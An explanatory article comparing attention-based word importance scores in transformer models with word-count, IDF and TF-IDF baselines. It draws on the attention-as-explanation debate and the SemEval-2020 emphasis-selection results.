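# Word counts and TF-IDF as baselines for attention-based measures of word importance

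## What is an attention-based score of word importance, and why does it need a baseline?

A word importance score is a number that rates how much a word in a text matters for a given purpose. A designer might use such scores to choose which words on a poster to set in bold, and a speech recognition developer might use them to tell harmless captioning errors from ones that ruin a sentence. The oldest scores are based on word counts, because rare words tend to carry more of a text's content than common ones. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also computed scores from the internal values of language models. Nearly all of these models are transformers, neural networks that represent each word by mixing in information from the words around it. The attention weights are the proportions of that mixture, and researchers often treat a large weight as a sign that a word is important.

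But people also tend to judge rare words important, so an attention score that only favoured rare words would match human judgements fairly often. A table of word counts would do the same with a tiny fraction of the computation.

### From tokens to attention weights

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are whole words for common vocabulary and fragments for much of the rest. A transformer represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. BERT, an early and much-studied transformer from Google, has 12 layers of 12 heads in its base version, and Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 heads in *What Does BERT Look At?*. BERT also adds special tokens to its input. It puts CLS at the start, and the final vector of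 this token serves as a summary of the text in classification tasks. It puts SEP, a separator, at the end of each passage.

The formula for a head comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that token. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack these vectors for the whole text. The dot product of one token's query and another's key measures how well the two match. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each key vector, keeps these products from growing too large. The softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each result and divides by the total, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. The token's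 output is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Take the sentence "The volcano erupted", with invented numbers and keys of length four, so that the divisor is 2. To update "erupted", the head multiplies its query with the three keys. Let the products be 0 for "the", 4 for "volcano" and 2 for "erupted" itself. Division by 2 gives 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which total 11.11, and the weights are therefore 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the output is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or about (0.33, 1.58). The head does the same for the other two words, and the result is a square matrix with one row for each word that it updates:

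| Word that the head updates | Weight on "the" | Weight on "volcano" | Weight on "erupted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| volcano | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| erupted | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Column average | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a word's contribution depends on the length of its transformed value vector as well as its attention weight. For example, if the value vector of "volcano" shrank to (0, 0.1), the word would add only 0.07 to the output with a weight of 0.67, less than "the" adds with a weight of 0.09.

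### From a matrix to one score per word

A readout is the rule that turns these matrices into a single number per word. The simplest is the column average in the last line of the table, which makes "volcano" the most important word. Shin, Kim and Lee (2020), in *IDS at SemEval-2020 Task 10*, used it to choose words to emphasize in posters and advertisements, reasoning that a word deserves emphasis if it contributes strongly to the representations of the other words. They also tried the row of the SEP token and the row of the CLS token, which contains the weights that the words receive when the head updates the summary vector. BERT-base has 144 heads, so these three readouts give 432 possible scores for each word, and "the attention score" is undefined until someone chooses a head and a readout.

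Some of these choices have side effects. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 goes to SEP, which leaves less than half for the actual words. GPT-type models mask the matrix so that each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, which gives early words more weight simply because of their position. Applying such a mask to the example sentence raises the column average of "the" from 0.20 to 0.45 and lowers that of "erupted" from 0.36 to 0.08, although no query or key has changed. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) therefore averages each column only over the positions that can draw on the token. This raises "erupted" back to 0.24 and gives "volcano" clearly the highest score, at 0.70.

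Engineers still use column scores to save memory. A language model caches the keys and values of past tokens, and one scoring rule in *DepthKV* (2026) adds up the attention each token receives from later ones, so that the lowest-scoring tokens can be removed from the cache. *BeaconKV* (2026) describes a common variant that counts only the attention from the most recent tokens.

All these readouts depend on what *LLMs Explain't* (2026) calls token continuity, the assumption that the vector at a given position in a high layer still stands for the word that entered there. But by that layer the vector is a blend of many words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), Abnar and Zuidema propose a readout called attention flow, which tries to trace the blend back to the input words. They represent the network as a graph, with a node for each token in each layer and an edge for each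 attention weight. Because a transformer layer adds its input to its output, they average each attention matrix (itself the mean over the layer's heads) with an identity matrix, so that half of every token's weight goes to its own previous state. They then treat each edge as a pipe whose capacity is its weight, and compute the maximum flow from a node at the top, usually CLS, down to each input word.

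Suppose the example matrix applies in two successive layers. Three routes lead from "erupted" at the top to "volcano" at the bottom, one through each word in the middle. Each route's capacity is the smallest weight along it, here 0.05, 0.33 and 0.33, and the flow is the sum, 0.71. A related method, attention rollout, multiplies the weights along each route instead of taking the smallest, and the sum is then 0.42.

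Abnar and Zuidema compared the readouts with blank-out scores, which measure how much the model's prediction changes when an unknown-word token replaces each input token in turn. In a small model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, the rank correlation with these scores was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.70 for attention flow. In a model for film-review sentiment, they compared the readouts with input gradients (the sensitivity of the output to small changes in each token), and the correlations were 0.09 and 0.14. The choice of readout can therefore matter a great deal, but a better readout does not make attention agree well with other importance measures in every model.

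The last step is to merge the pieces of split words. Clark and colleagues add up the weights that a word's pieces receive and average the pieces' rows, so that each row still totals 1. Shin and colleagues take the average in both cases. A word in three pieces with a weight of 0.1 each therefore scores 0.3 under the first rule and 0.1 under the second. Since tokenisers split mostly rare words, adding up the weights favours rare words even if the model gives every piece the same weight.

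### What "important" can mean

Researchers have compared attention scores with at least three things they call importance. The most obvious is what people judge to be important. Kafle and Huenerfauth (2018), in *A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts*, collected such judgements because some recognition errors harm deaf and hard-of-hearing people who follow meetings through automatic captions more than others do, while the usual error rate counts all wrong words alike. They defined a word's importance as the degree to which a reader would fail to understand an utterance if that word were missing from the transcript. Two annotators pictured each word as a blank and scored it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Scores below 0.3 were for words that a speaker could omit with little consequence, and scores of 0.6 or higher were for words whose loss would change the message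 significantly. Together the annotators scored more than 25,000 tokens of Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations. On the roughly 3,100 tokens that both scored, their agreement was 0.89 on a coefficient that equals 1 for identical scores.

Two annotators are few, and annotators given other instructions agree less. In *InsBERT*, Osuský, Javorský and Bojar (2024) state that word importance depends on its intended use. They asked three people to rank at most a tenth of the words in 50 short passages, and the correlation between the rankings averaged 0.563. The poster texts of Shin and colleagues have a different kind of label, because nine annotators chose whether or not to emphasise each word. For "In honor of the brave", seven chose "honor" and seven chose "brave", while two chose "In" and one each chose "of" and "the".

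Gaze data are eye-tracking records of how long readers look at each word. Kafle and Huenerfauth note that the eye often skips words that are short or easy to predict, so looking time reflects a word's length and predictability as well as any judgement of its importance. A reader may skip "not" in "not good" and still call it the most important word in the phrase.

Importance can also mean influence on the model's own prediction. If a sentiment classifier ignores negation, "not" has no importance in this sense, even if people consider it important. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) uses the field's usual terms for this distinction, calling an attention pattern plausible if it matches human intuition and faithful if it correctly describes what causes the output. A pattern can easily have one property without the other, so how well it matches human labels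 doesn't establish whether the words it highlights influence the prediction.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) questioned whether attention weights are faithful. They trained text classifiers and question-answering models with an attention layer, then compared the weights with two other measures of a word's influence: gradients and the effect of leaving the word out. For their main type of network, the average rank correlation between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. They could also often replace the weights with very different ones without changing the prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the model's output was the same.

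Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers. Removing the item with the largest weight usually did not change the decision. When they removed items in order from largest weight to smallest, the decision often changed sooner than with a random order, but in many cases later than with an order based on gradients. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

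In reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and had looked for new weights separately for every text. They also argued that an explanation is not worthless just because others exist, and wrote that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". They then trained models with all weights fixed at the same value. On a news classification task, the accuracy score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights there can hardly be informative either way. On a medical task, the learned weights did carry information. A simpler network without access to context scored 0.753 using these weights, against 0.404 with equal weights.

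Most of this debate concerned BiLSTMs, an older kind of network with a single attention layer, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observes. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable. Work on more recent models tends to support the sceptics. Cunningham and Muça Cirone deleted tokens in four models of seven to eight billion parameters and found raw attention weights less faithful than three measures that take the value vectors into account. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%. Retrieval from context hardly changed in two models, showed a net change of about zero in another, and seemed to get worse in the largest.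 However, they confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the tests that showed no effect on behaviour used distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

### The case for a frequency baseline

Attention may still indicate which words people find important. Someone picking words for a poster need not care what drives the model's predictions. But agreement with human labels means little without a comparison. Clark and colleagues, for example, tested whether single BERT heads connect words that stand in a given grammatical relation. For nouns that modify another noun, the best head was right 70.4% of the time, and always guessing the next word was right 70.2% of the time. For articles and other determiners, the best head reached 94.3% and the same guess 51.7%, so that head plainly captures more than word position.

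For word importance, the counterpart of guessing the next word is a table of word counts. The simplest score from such a table is the inverse count, which is one divided by the number of times a word occurs in a reference corpus. For the phrase "In honor of the brave", "honor" and "brave" score highest because they are far rarer than "in", "of" and "the". The annotators chose the same two words, even though the inverse count gives a word the same score in every sentence.

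If an attention score agrees with the labels just as well as this list does, the agreement is no evidence that attention responds to meaning or context, because the list uses neither. Large weights on rare tokens would be enough to produce it. If attention correlated at 0.7 with rarity, and rarity at 0.7 with the labels, attention and labels would correlate at about 0.49 without any further connection between them. *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT* (2022) does report heads whose CLS weights correlate at up to 0.531 with a standard measure of rarity, though only after fine-tuning.

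A random baseline cannot detect this, since it shows only whether a score is better than chance, and word counts are better than chance too. On the poster texts of Shin and colleagues, where a perfect ranking would score 1, a random order scored 0.327 and the inverse count scored 0.489. TF-IDF, which combines a word's frequency in the text with its rarity elsewhere, scored 0.515. A new method that reached 0.49 would score about 50% higher than the random order but only match the inverse count, which takes one division per word to compute. On the rankings of Osuský and colleagues, a random order correlated at 0.256 with the human reference and TF-IDF at only 0.309, so beating TF-IDF is less of an achievement there than on the posters.

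Word counts also give every occurrence of a word the same score, whichever corpus they come from. One of the poster texts reads "Beauty is not in the face; beauty is a light in the heart." The annotators ranked the first "Beauty" second among the words to emphasise and left the repetition outside the top four. A count table that ignores capital letters gives both the same score, but their attention scores can differ.

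## How do word counts and TF-IDF score importance?

Researchers began to score words by counting them so that they could summarize articles automatically and search document collections. Work on summaries led to counts within a single text, work on search led to counts across many texts, and TF-IDF multiplies the two.

### From automatic abstracts to document search

*The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts* (1958), by IBM researcher Hans Peter Luhn, describes a program that scanned the full text of an article, computed each word's significance from its frequency and distribution, and then scored the sentences. It printed the highest-scoring sentences as an "Auto-Abstract".

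Luhn drew two cut-offs on the list of words ranked by frequency, as van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Automatic Text Analysis* explains. Luhn considered words above the upper cut-off too common to contribute to the content, and words below the lower one too rare. He assumed that a word's power to discriminate content peaked halfway between the two. No theory fixed the cut-offs, so users had to find them by trial and error. Later systems applied the upper cut-off with a stop list, a fixed list of words such as "the" and "of" that the program deletes.

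In *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, Spärck Jones (1972) removed the most frequent terms from search requests for three test collections, and searches then missed many relevant documents. In one collection, of 200 documents on aerodynamics, the word stem "flow-" occurred in 144 documents and 12 of the 42 requests. In another, the highest share of relevant documents that a search could find fell from 75% to 25%.

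She therefore kept every term, but gave less weight to terms that appeared in more documents. Her original weight was a whole number that dropped by one each time the number of documents containing the term doubled. In the collection of 200 documents, a term found in three had a weight of 7 and a term found in 90 had a weight of 2. This weighting improved the search results in all three collections.

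Spärck Jones called this property of a term its specificity, and argued that it depends on how people use the term, not on what it means. "Tea" has a narrower meaning than "beverage", but if nearly every document in a collection mentions tea, the word does little to narrow a search. Every count-based score likewise describes how a word is used in a particular collection.

### The formulas

The modern formulas use six counts. Let $N$ be the number of documents in the reference corpus, $n$ the number of those documents that contain the word, $c$ the number of times the word occurs in the corpus, and $C$ the total number of words in the corpus. In the text being scored, let $f$ be the number of times the word occurs and $L$ the total number of words.

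| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Inverse count | $1/c$ |
| Term frequency (TF) | $f/L$ |
| Inverse document frequency (IDF) | $\log(N/n)$ |
| TF-IDF | $(f/L)\times\log(N/n)$ |
| Smoothed IDF | $\log\big((1+N)/(1+n)\big)+1$ |
| Inverse collection frequency | $\log(C/c)$ |
| Smooth inverse frequency | $a/(a+c/C)$, with a small constant $a$ |

*Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (Ahmed, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026) credits the product of TF and IDF to Salton and Yang. It uses the raw count $f$ instead of $f/L$, which does not affect the relative scores of words within one text because they all have the same $L$. A binary variant replaces $f$ with 1 for every word present, so it ignores repetition.

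The chance that a document drawn at random from the collection contains the word is about $n/N$. IDF is the negative logarithm of that chance, since $-\log(n/N)=\log(N/n)$. A word that appears in every document has a probability of 1 and an IDF of 0, and IDF rises as fewer documents contain the word.

IDF uses a logarithm because search engines add up the weights of the words that a document shares with a request. Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, notes that if two words occur independently, the chance of finding both is the product of their separate chances. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so adding IDF scores is then the right way to combine them. Real words are not independent, as Robertson acknowledges, but the argument still favours a logarithm over the plain ratio $N/n$. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect ranking, because changing it multiplies every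 score by the same constant, which is 1.44 when moving from natural logarithms to base 2.

As a negative log probability, IDF also resembles the measure of information in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Robertson finds it problematic to treat IDF as the amount of information a word carries, partly because Shannon's theory concerns the next message in a stream, while IDF concerns documents drawn from a collection. He finds a sounder basis for IDF in models that rank documents by their probability of being relevant to a request. These models give a good reason to use IDF in search, but they don't show that a reader would miss a high-IDF word more than a low-IDF word, which is closer to what human importance labels measure.

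The inverse count, the inverse collection frequency and the smooth inverse frequency all fall as $c$ rises, so they always rank the words of a text identically. Their values differ, however, which affects averages and ordinary correlations. With $a$ at 0.0001, a word that makes up one millionth of the corpus already has a smooth inverse frequency of 0.99. Rarer words can hardly score higher on that measure, but their inverse collection frequency keeps rising.

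Schmidt (2019), in *Improving a tf-idf weighted document vector embedding*, compared IDF with smooth inverse frequency as weights for averaging the word vectors of travel reviews to represent the whole text. IDF did better in all 120 comparisons. Smooth inverse frequency had done better on single sentences in the study that introduced it. Schmidt suggests that his very large reference corpus and longer texts may explain the difference, so neither weight is the better baseline in general.

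### A worked example

The poster text "In honor of the brave" illustrates the scores on a short text. The counts below are invented for a reference corpus of 10,000 documents and one million words, and they ignore capital letters. The logarithms are natural, and $a$ is 0.0001.

| Word | Occurrences | Documents | Inverse count | IDF | TF-IDF | Smoothed IDF | Smooth inverse frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
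| in | 20,000 | 8,200 | 0.00005 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 1.20 | 0.005 |
| honor | 50 | 40 | 0.02 | 5.52 | 1.104 | 6.50 | 0.67 |
| of | 30,000 | 9,200 | 0.00003 | 0.08 | 0.017 | 1.08 | 0.003 |
| the | 60,000 | 9,900 | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 1.01 | 0.002 |
| brave | 40 | 32 | 0.025 | 5.74 | 1.149 | 6.71 | 0.71 |

For "brave", the IDF is the logarithm of 10,000/32, or 5.74. The word makes up one fifth of the text, so its TF is 0.2 and its TF-IDF is 1.149. All five scores produce the same order: "brave", "honor", "in", "of", "the".

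TF doesn't affect the ranking here because each word occurs once. Every word has a TF of 0.2, so TF-IDF is IDF divided by five. In most single sentences, TF-IDF therefore ranks words only by rarity. The exceptions are sentences that repeat a word. In "Beauty is not in the face; beauty is a light in the heart", a count that ignores capitals gives "beauty" a TF of 2/13 and "face" a TF of 1/13, so "beauty" scores twice as high as an equally rare word that occurs once. The TF of "is", "in" and "the" also doubles, but their IDF is so low that they stay at the bottom of the ranking.

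In a long document, repetition can change the ranking. Suppose a 500-word article contains "honor" six times, "brave" once and "the" 30 times. "Brave" still has a higher IDF than "honor", but "honor" has a higher TF-IDF score (0.066 versus 0.011) because it appears six times as often. "The" remains last at 0.0006.

Smoothing can change this order. With the smoothed IDF from the table, "honor" scores 0.078, "the" 0.061 and "brave" 0.013. The added 1 keeps a word's weight at about 1 even if nearly every document contains it, so 30 occurrences are enough to put "the" far above "brave". Two papers can therefore both report a "TF-IDF baseline" but use formulas that give "the" very different importance.

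### Choices that change the baseline

The choice of reference corpus can change a word's score more than the choice of formula. "Flow-" occurs in 144 of the 200 aerodynamics documents, so its IDF there is 0.33. If it occurred in 100 of the 10,000 invented general documents, its IDF would be 4.6. The word would get almost as little weight as "the" in a baseline built from aerodynamics papers, but would be a keyword in one built from news. Shin and colleagues took their counts from the training sentences of the same poster dataset, so a word common on posters scores low even if it is rare in ordinary English.

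A word's IDF also depends on the age of the corpus. In *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, Church and Gale studied 53 words that each occurred between 1,000 and 1,020 times in Associated Press news stories from 1989. The words' IDFs in 1989 correlated at 0.75 with their IDFs in 1990, but only at 0.48 with those in 1992.

A small corpus also narrows the range of IDF values. In *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, Li, Larson and Leach (2026) use TF-IDF to give some tokens more weight than others while training a language model. Counting over the full training data would take too much computation, so they count over the 16 most recent batches of eight sequences each, or 128 sequences. Under their smoothed formula, a token in all 128 has an IDF of 1 and a token in just one has an IDF of 5.17. With ten times as many sequences, the maximum would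 be 7.46. The small corpus also gives many tokens the same IDF, since a moderately rare word and an extremely rare one may each appear in a single sequence.

The inverse count and plain IDF are both undefined for a word missing from the corpus, because both divide by zero. Shin and colleagues avoid this in their TF-IDF by adding 1 to the number of sentences that contain the word, so an unseen word gets the maximum IDF, $\log N$. In the invented corpus that would be 9.21, against 5.71 for "brave", so a misspelling such as "braev" would count as the most important word in the phrase. Their inverse count has no such correction. One remedy is add-one smoothing, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe for word probabilities in *Agentic Large Language Models*. It adds 1 to every count before any division, so an unseen word has an inverse count of 1 and a word seen once has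 0.5. The misspelling still ranks first, so a careful baseline might need a cap on the score of unseen words, or a larger corpus.

A case-sensitive table counts "In" and "in" as different words. If 2,000 of the 20,000 occurrences of "in" stand at the start of a sentence, "In" gets ten times the inverse count of the merged word, only because of its position. Case can also be informative, since it separates "Brown" the surname from "brown" the colour. For a fair comparison, the researcher should report whether the counts are case-sensitive and check whether that choice affects the result.

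The unit of counting raises a similar problem, because tokenisers split mostly rare words. Li and colleagues count tokens, while Shin and colleagues count words. Suppose a tokeniser splits "bravest" into "brav" and "est". The whole word occurs in two of the 10,000 invented documents, so its IDF is 8.52. But "brav" occurs in 20 documents and "est", which also ends "fastest" and "biggest", in 3,000, so the pieces score 6.21 and 1.20. Their average is 3.71, which puts the rare "bravest" below the more common "brave". A baseline that averages the pieces would understate how well rarity alone can identify important words, and an attention score could beat it merely because splitting had lowered the scores of some rare words.

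### Why burstiness marks topics better than rarity

The remaining choice is whether to count the documents that contain a word or the word's total occurrences. This seems to make little difference. Church and Gale found a correlation of −0.994 between IDF and the logarithm of the word count for 193 words from a 50-million-word news corpus, so a word's count predicts its IDF very closely.

The small remainder is informative, however. In the 1989 news stories, "boycott" occurred 1,009 times and "somewhat" 1,013 times, so their inverse counts are nearly equal. But "boycott" occurred in only 676 stories, and "somewhat" in 979. A story that contains "boycott" is likely to be about a boycott and to repeat the word, whereas "somewhat" could appear once in a story on any subject. A word's tendency to cluster in a few documents is called burstiness.

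Church and Gale asked how many stories would contain a word if its occurrences fell at random. A word that occurs $c$ times in $N$ documents averages $\theta=c/N$ occurrences per document. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model of random scatter, a document has none with probability $e^{-\theta}$, so about $N(1-e^{-\theta})$ documents should contain the word. With 85,432 stories, this predicts 1,003 stories for "boycott" and 1,007 for "somewhat". The prediction is nearly right for "somewhat" but far too high for "boycott".

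They call the gap between the observed and the predicted IDF the residual IDF:

$$\text{residual IDF}=\log_2\frac{N}{n}-\log_2\frac{1}{1-e^{-c/N}}$$

In base 2, ordinary IDF is only modestly higher for "boycott" (7.0) than for "somewhat" (6.4), but residual IDF is about fourteen times as high for "boycott" (0.57) as for "somewhat" (0.04).

The same pattern holds across Church and Gale's 53 words of nearly equal count. The words in the fewest stories include "governors", "festival" and "gang", and those in the most include "fairly", "somewhat" and "noting". Church and Gale judged by inspection that the words in fewer stories have more content. They had no annotators, so this is weaker evidence than a test against human labels, but the contrast is clear, and word frequency cannot explain it because the counts are nearly equal.

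The largest residuals belonged to words in the middle of the frequency range. Church and Gale therefore conjectured that the best keywords lie there, although the usual practice gives the rarest words the highest weights. This agrees with Luhn's view of middling frequencies and adds a reason for it, since a word cannot cluster in a few documents if it occurs only once in the corpus or appears in every document. *Automatic Text Analysis* reports a similar conclusion from Salton and Yang, who found middle-frequency terms most useful when their occurrences were unevenly spread, but the evidence was too limited for a more precise statement, according to the chapter.

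TF-IDF captures some of this without a separate formula. It gives high weight to words that are frequent in one document and uncommon elsewhere, which is how a bursty word behaves (*A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme*, 2025). Ahmed and colleagues made the connection more exact. They compared a model in which a word has the same chance of occurring in every document with one in which that chance varies, and derived a score for how much better the second model fits. The formula for this score includes two variants of TF-IDF as terms. In simulated data, the score correlated at 0.93 with a word's total TF-IDF across documents.

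Most of this advantage disappears on a single sentence, because a word has little chance to repeat. Any remaining information about burstiness has to come from the reference corpus, and its documents must be long enough for words to recur in them. When each document is a poster slogan, a word's document count nearly equals its occurrence count. TF-IDF's small lead over the inverse count on the poster texts must therefore come from the few cases where the formulas can disagree: repeated words, unseen words, and words that the two counts rank differently. Document counts from full-length articles could give a stronger baseline for short texts without being harder to compute.

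### What word counts leave out

All these scores treat a text as an unordered bag of words, so each word scores the same in "The dog bit the man" as in "The man bit the dog". The scores also ignore a word's sense in context. "Brave" has one count whether it means courageous people or is a verb, as in "brave the cold". Nor do the scores depend on the task. A reader might use "dull" to tell whether a film review is favourable and the director's name to tell which film it concerns, but each word's score is the same for both questions.

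Suppose a driver about to cross a bridge is warned, "Thaddeus says the bridge is not safe". If "Thaddeus" occurs in one of the 10,000 invented documents and "not" in 6,000, their IDF scores are 9.21 and 0.51. Yet the name hardly matters to the driver, while removing "not" would reverse the message. Residual IDF lowers the name's score to about zero if the name occurs only once in the corpus. But it also gives "not" a score close to zero, because "not" is spread fairly evenly across documents, as function words tend to be.

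## Does attention pick out emphasised words better than TF-IDF?

Shin and colleagues compared attention scores and both frequency baselines with human annotators' choices on the same short texts. The best single attention head did better than their version of TF-IDF, scoring 0.629 on the test set against 0.518. A random order scored 0.318, and a perfect ranking would score 1. But the researchers needed human labels to find that head, and they computed the baselines from a very small corpus, so the size of the lead is hard to interpret.

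### The emphasis task

The study was an entry in a shared task, a competition in which many teams build systems for the same data. The goal was to choose words to emphasise from the plain text alone, so that design software could suggest them to its users (*SemEval-2020 Task 10*, 2020). Shirani, Dernoncourt and colleagues had introduced the problem in *Learning Emphasis Selection for Written Text in Visual Media* (2019) because such software laid out text mainly by visual attributes like word length, and could emphasise the wrong words.

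The organisers split 3,876 texts of 2 to 38 words into 2,741 for training, 392 for validation and 743 for testing, according to Bestgen (2020), in *LAST at SemEval-2020 Task 10*. The validation texts average 11 tokens, counting punctuation. Singhal, Dhull and colleagues (2020), in *IITK at SemEval-2020 Task 10*, report that over two thirds of the data are quotations from well-known authors. The rest come from posters, flyers and advertisements.

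A word's gold score, which a system should reproduce, is the share of the nine annotators who emphasised it. The annotators often disagreed. On the first version of the poster texts, Shirani and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Bestgen found that the quotation "You're never a loser until you quit trying" occurs twice in the training set with different labels. In one set of labels, eight annotators chose "quit" and one chose "never". In the other, all nine chose "never" and seven chose "quit". A system that reproduced one set exactly would still get the top word wrong on the other, so even an excellent system will score well below 1.

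The task's measure, Match-m, compares the $m$ words with the highest gold scores, $S_m(x)$, with the $m$ words that the system ranks highest, $\hat S_m(x)$. It takes the share of words that the two sets have in common and averages it over all texts $x$ in the dataset $D$:

$$\text{Match}_m=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|S_m(x)\cap\hat S_m(x)|}{m}$$

The ranking score is the mean of Match-1, Match-2, Match-3 and Match-4. Shin and colleagues work through the text "Beauty is not in the face; beauty is a light in the heart", using the best head of DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT:

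| m | Annotators' top words | Attention head's top words | In common | Match-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heart | light | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | heart, Beauty | light, face | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | heart, Beauty, light | light, face, Beauty | 2 | 0.667 |
| 4 | heart, Beauty, light, in, the | light, face, Beauty, beauty | 2 | 0.5 |

The annotators' last row has five words because "in" and "the" tie for fourth place. The ranking score is (0 + 0 + 0.667 + 0.5)/4, or 0.292. The head picked out two of the annotators' top three words, but its score is below the average for a random order because the measure counts the top word four times and the head missed that word.

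Short texts and ties raise every system's score. In a text of five words without ties, any four words must include at least three of the annotators' top four, and Bestgen calculates that the ranking score cannot fall below 0.27. In 30 of the training and validation texts, all words tie and every system scores 1. A random order therefore scores about a third, and gains are meaningful only relative to that score.

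### Attention heads against word counts

Shin and colleagues tested 16 pretrained models without changing their weights. For each model, they scored every attention head with each of three readouts (the column average, the CLS row and the SEP row) on the validation set and kept the best pair of head and readout. The column average was the best readout for 13 of the 16 models. They also built an ensemble by averaging the scores of the five best models. For comparison, they list the BiLSTM network that Shirani and colleagues trained on emphasis labels.

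| Score | Validation | Test | Validation texts with the correct top word, out of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.327 | 0.318 | 68 |
| Inverse count | 0.489 | 0.511 | 112 |
| TF-IDF | 0.515 | 0.518 | 120 |
| Best head of BERT-large | 0.642 | 0.629 | 176 |
| Best head of DistilBERT | 0.642 | 0.629 | 178 |
| Ensemble of five heads | 0.690 | 0.666 | 190 |
| Supervised model | 0.742 | 0.750 | 232 |

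TF-IDF achieves about 60% of the best head's gain over a random order on the validation set (0.187 against 0.315) and about 65% on the test set (0.201 against 0.311). Even the inverse count achieves 51% and 62%. The head and TF-IDF could succeed on different texts, so these percentages don't show how much of what the head does is a preference for rare words.

The remaining lead is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test texts. If the difference between the two methods' scores on a single text had a standard deviation of 0.4, which is probably an overestimate, the average over 743 texts would have a standard error of 0.015. The lead of 0.110 is more than seven times that. The lead is greatest at the top of the ranking, where DistilBERT's head finds the annotators' top word in 58 more validation texts than TF-IDF does, an increase of almost half.

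The head also ranks words differently from a count table. For "The bird a nest, the spider a web, man friendship", its top four words are "friendship", "web", "a" and "nest", while the annotators preferred "friendship", "bird", "nest" and "man". A score based only on rarity would not rank "a" third, so at least in this text the head responds to something other than rarity, although ranking "a" so high is a mistake.

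Three of the 16 models scored below both frequency baselines: GPT-2 (0.463), XLNet-large (0.447) and XLNet-base (0.429). GPT-2's best head gave its highest score to the first word of every validation text, as GPT-type models tend to do largely regardless of meaning. The first word was the right choice in 88 of the 392 texts. XLNet gave high scores to punctuation. XLNet-base ranked a full stop among the top four words in 289 texts, but the annotators did so in only 48 of those. A word count would avoid this mistake because the full stop is one of the most common tokens in the corpus.

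These failures come more from using attention to measure emphasis than from the models themselves. Morio, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *Hitachi at SemEval-2020 Task 10*, trained seven models further on the emphasis labels (fine-tuning). XLNet scored highest on the validation set (0.811) and GPT-2 lowest (0.767). The same two models ranked first and last in Singhal and colleagues' list, with 0.804 and 0.725. Even the weakest fine-tuned model outscored the attention ensemble, so a poor attention score is not evidence that a model lacks information about emphasis.

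### How much depends on choosing the head with labels?

Shin and colleagues used labelled examples to choose among combinations of head and readout, although they trained nothing and describe their method as "fully zero-shot", meaning that it uses no labelled examples of the task. They compared each of the 432 combinations in BERT-base and 1,152 in BERT-large with the validation labels, which consist of nearly 40,000 yes-or-no decisions by annotators.

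Choosing the best of many candidates produces a good validation score even if all of them are worthless, so it helps to estimate how high a score chance alone would produce. This estimate treats each of the 432 combinations as an independent random ranking. For a text of 11 words without ties, the ranking score of a random order has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Ties and unequal lengths change this a little, so the estimate uses 0.2. The average over 392 texts then has a standard deviation of 0.2/√392, or about 0.010. The highest of 432 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,152 lies about 3.3 above it. Starting from 0.327, the best random ranking would reach about 0.36 in both cases.

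This estimate is very unlikely to be much too low. A score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.327 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47, and even with that standard deviation, the best of 1,152 rankings would score only about 0.40. Real combinations are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because three of them share each head, so there are effectively fewer draws. The search alone therefore cannot explain a score of 0.642, or even one as high as the inverse count's 0.489.

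Selection could still have inflated the best head's validation score by a smaller amount, because real heads differ in quality and the luckiest of several good ones ranks first. The test set provides a check because it was not used to choose heads. The five selected heads scored between 0.012 and 0.017 lower on it than on validation. TF-IDF's score rose slightly, and the best head's lead over it shrank from 0.128 to 0.110. The ensemble's score fell further, by 0.024, perhaps because the validation labels were used twice, first to pick the heads and then to pick the five models.

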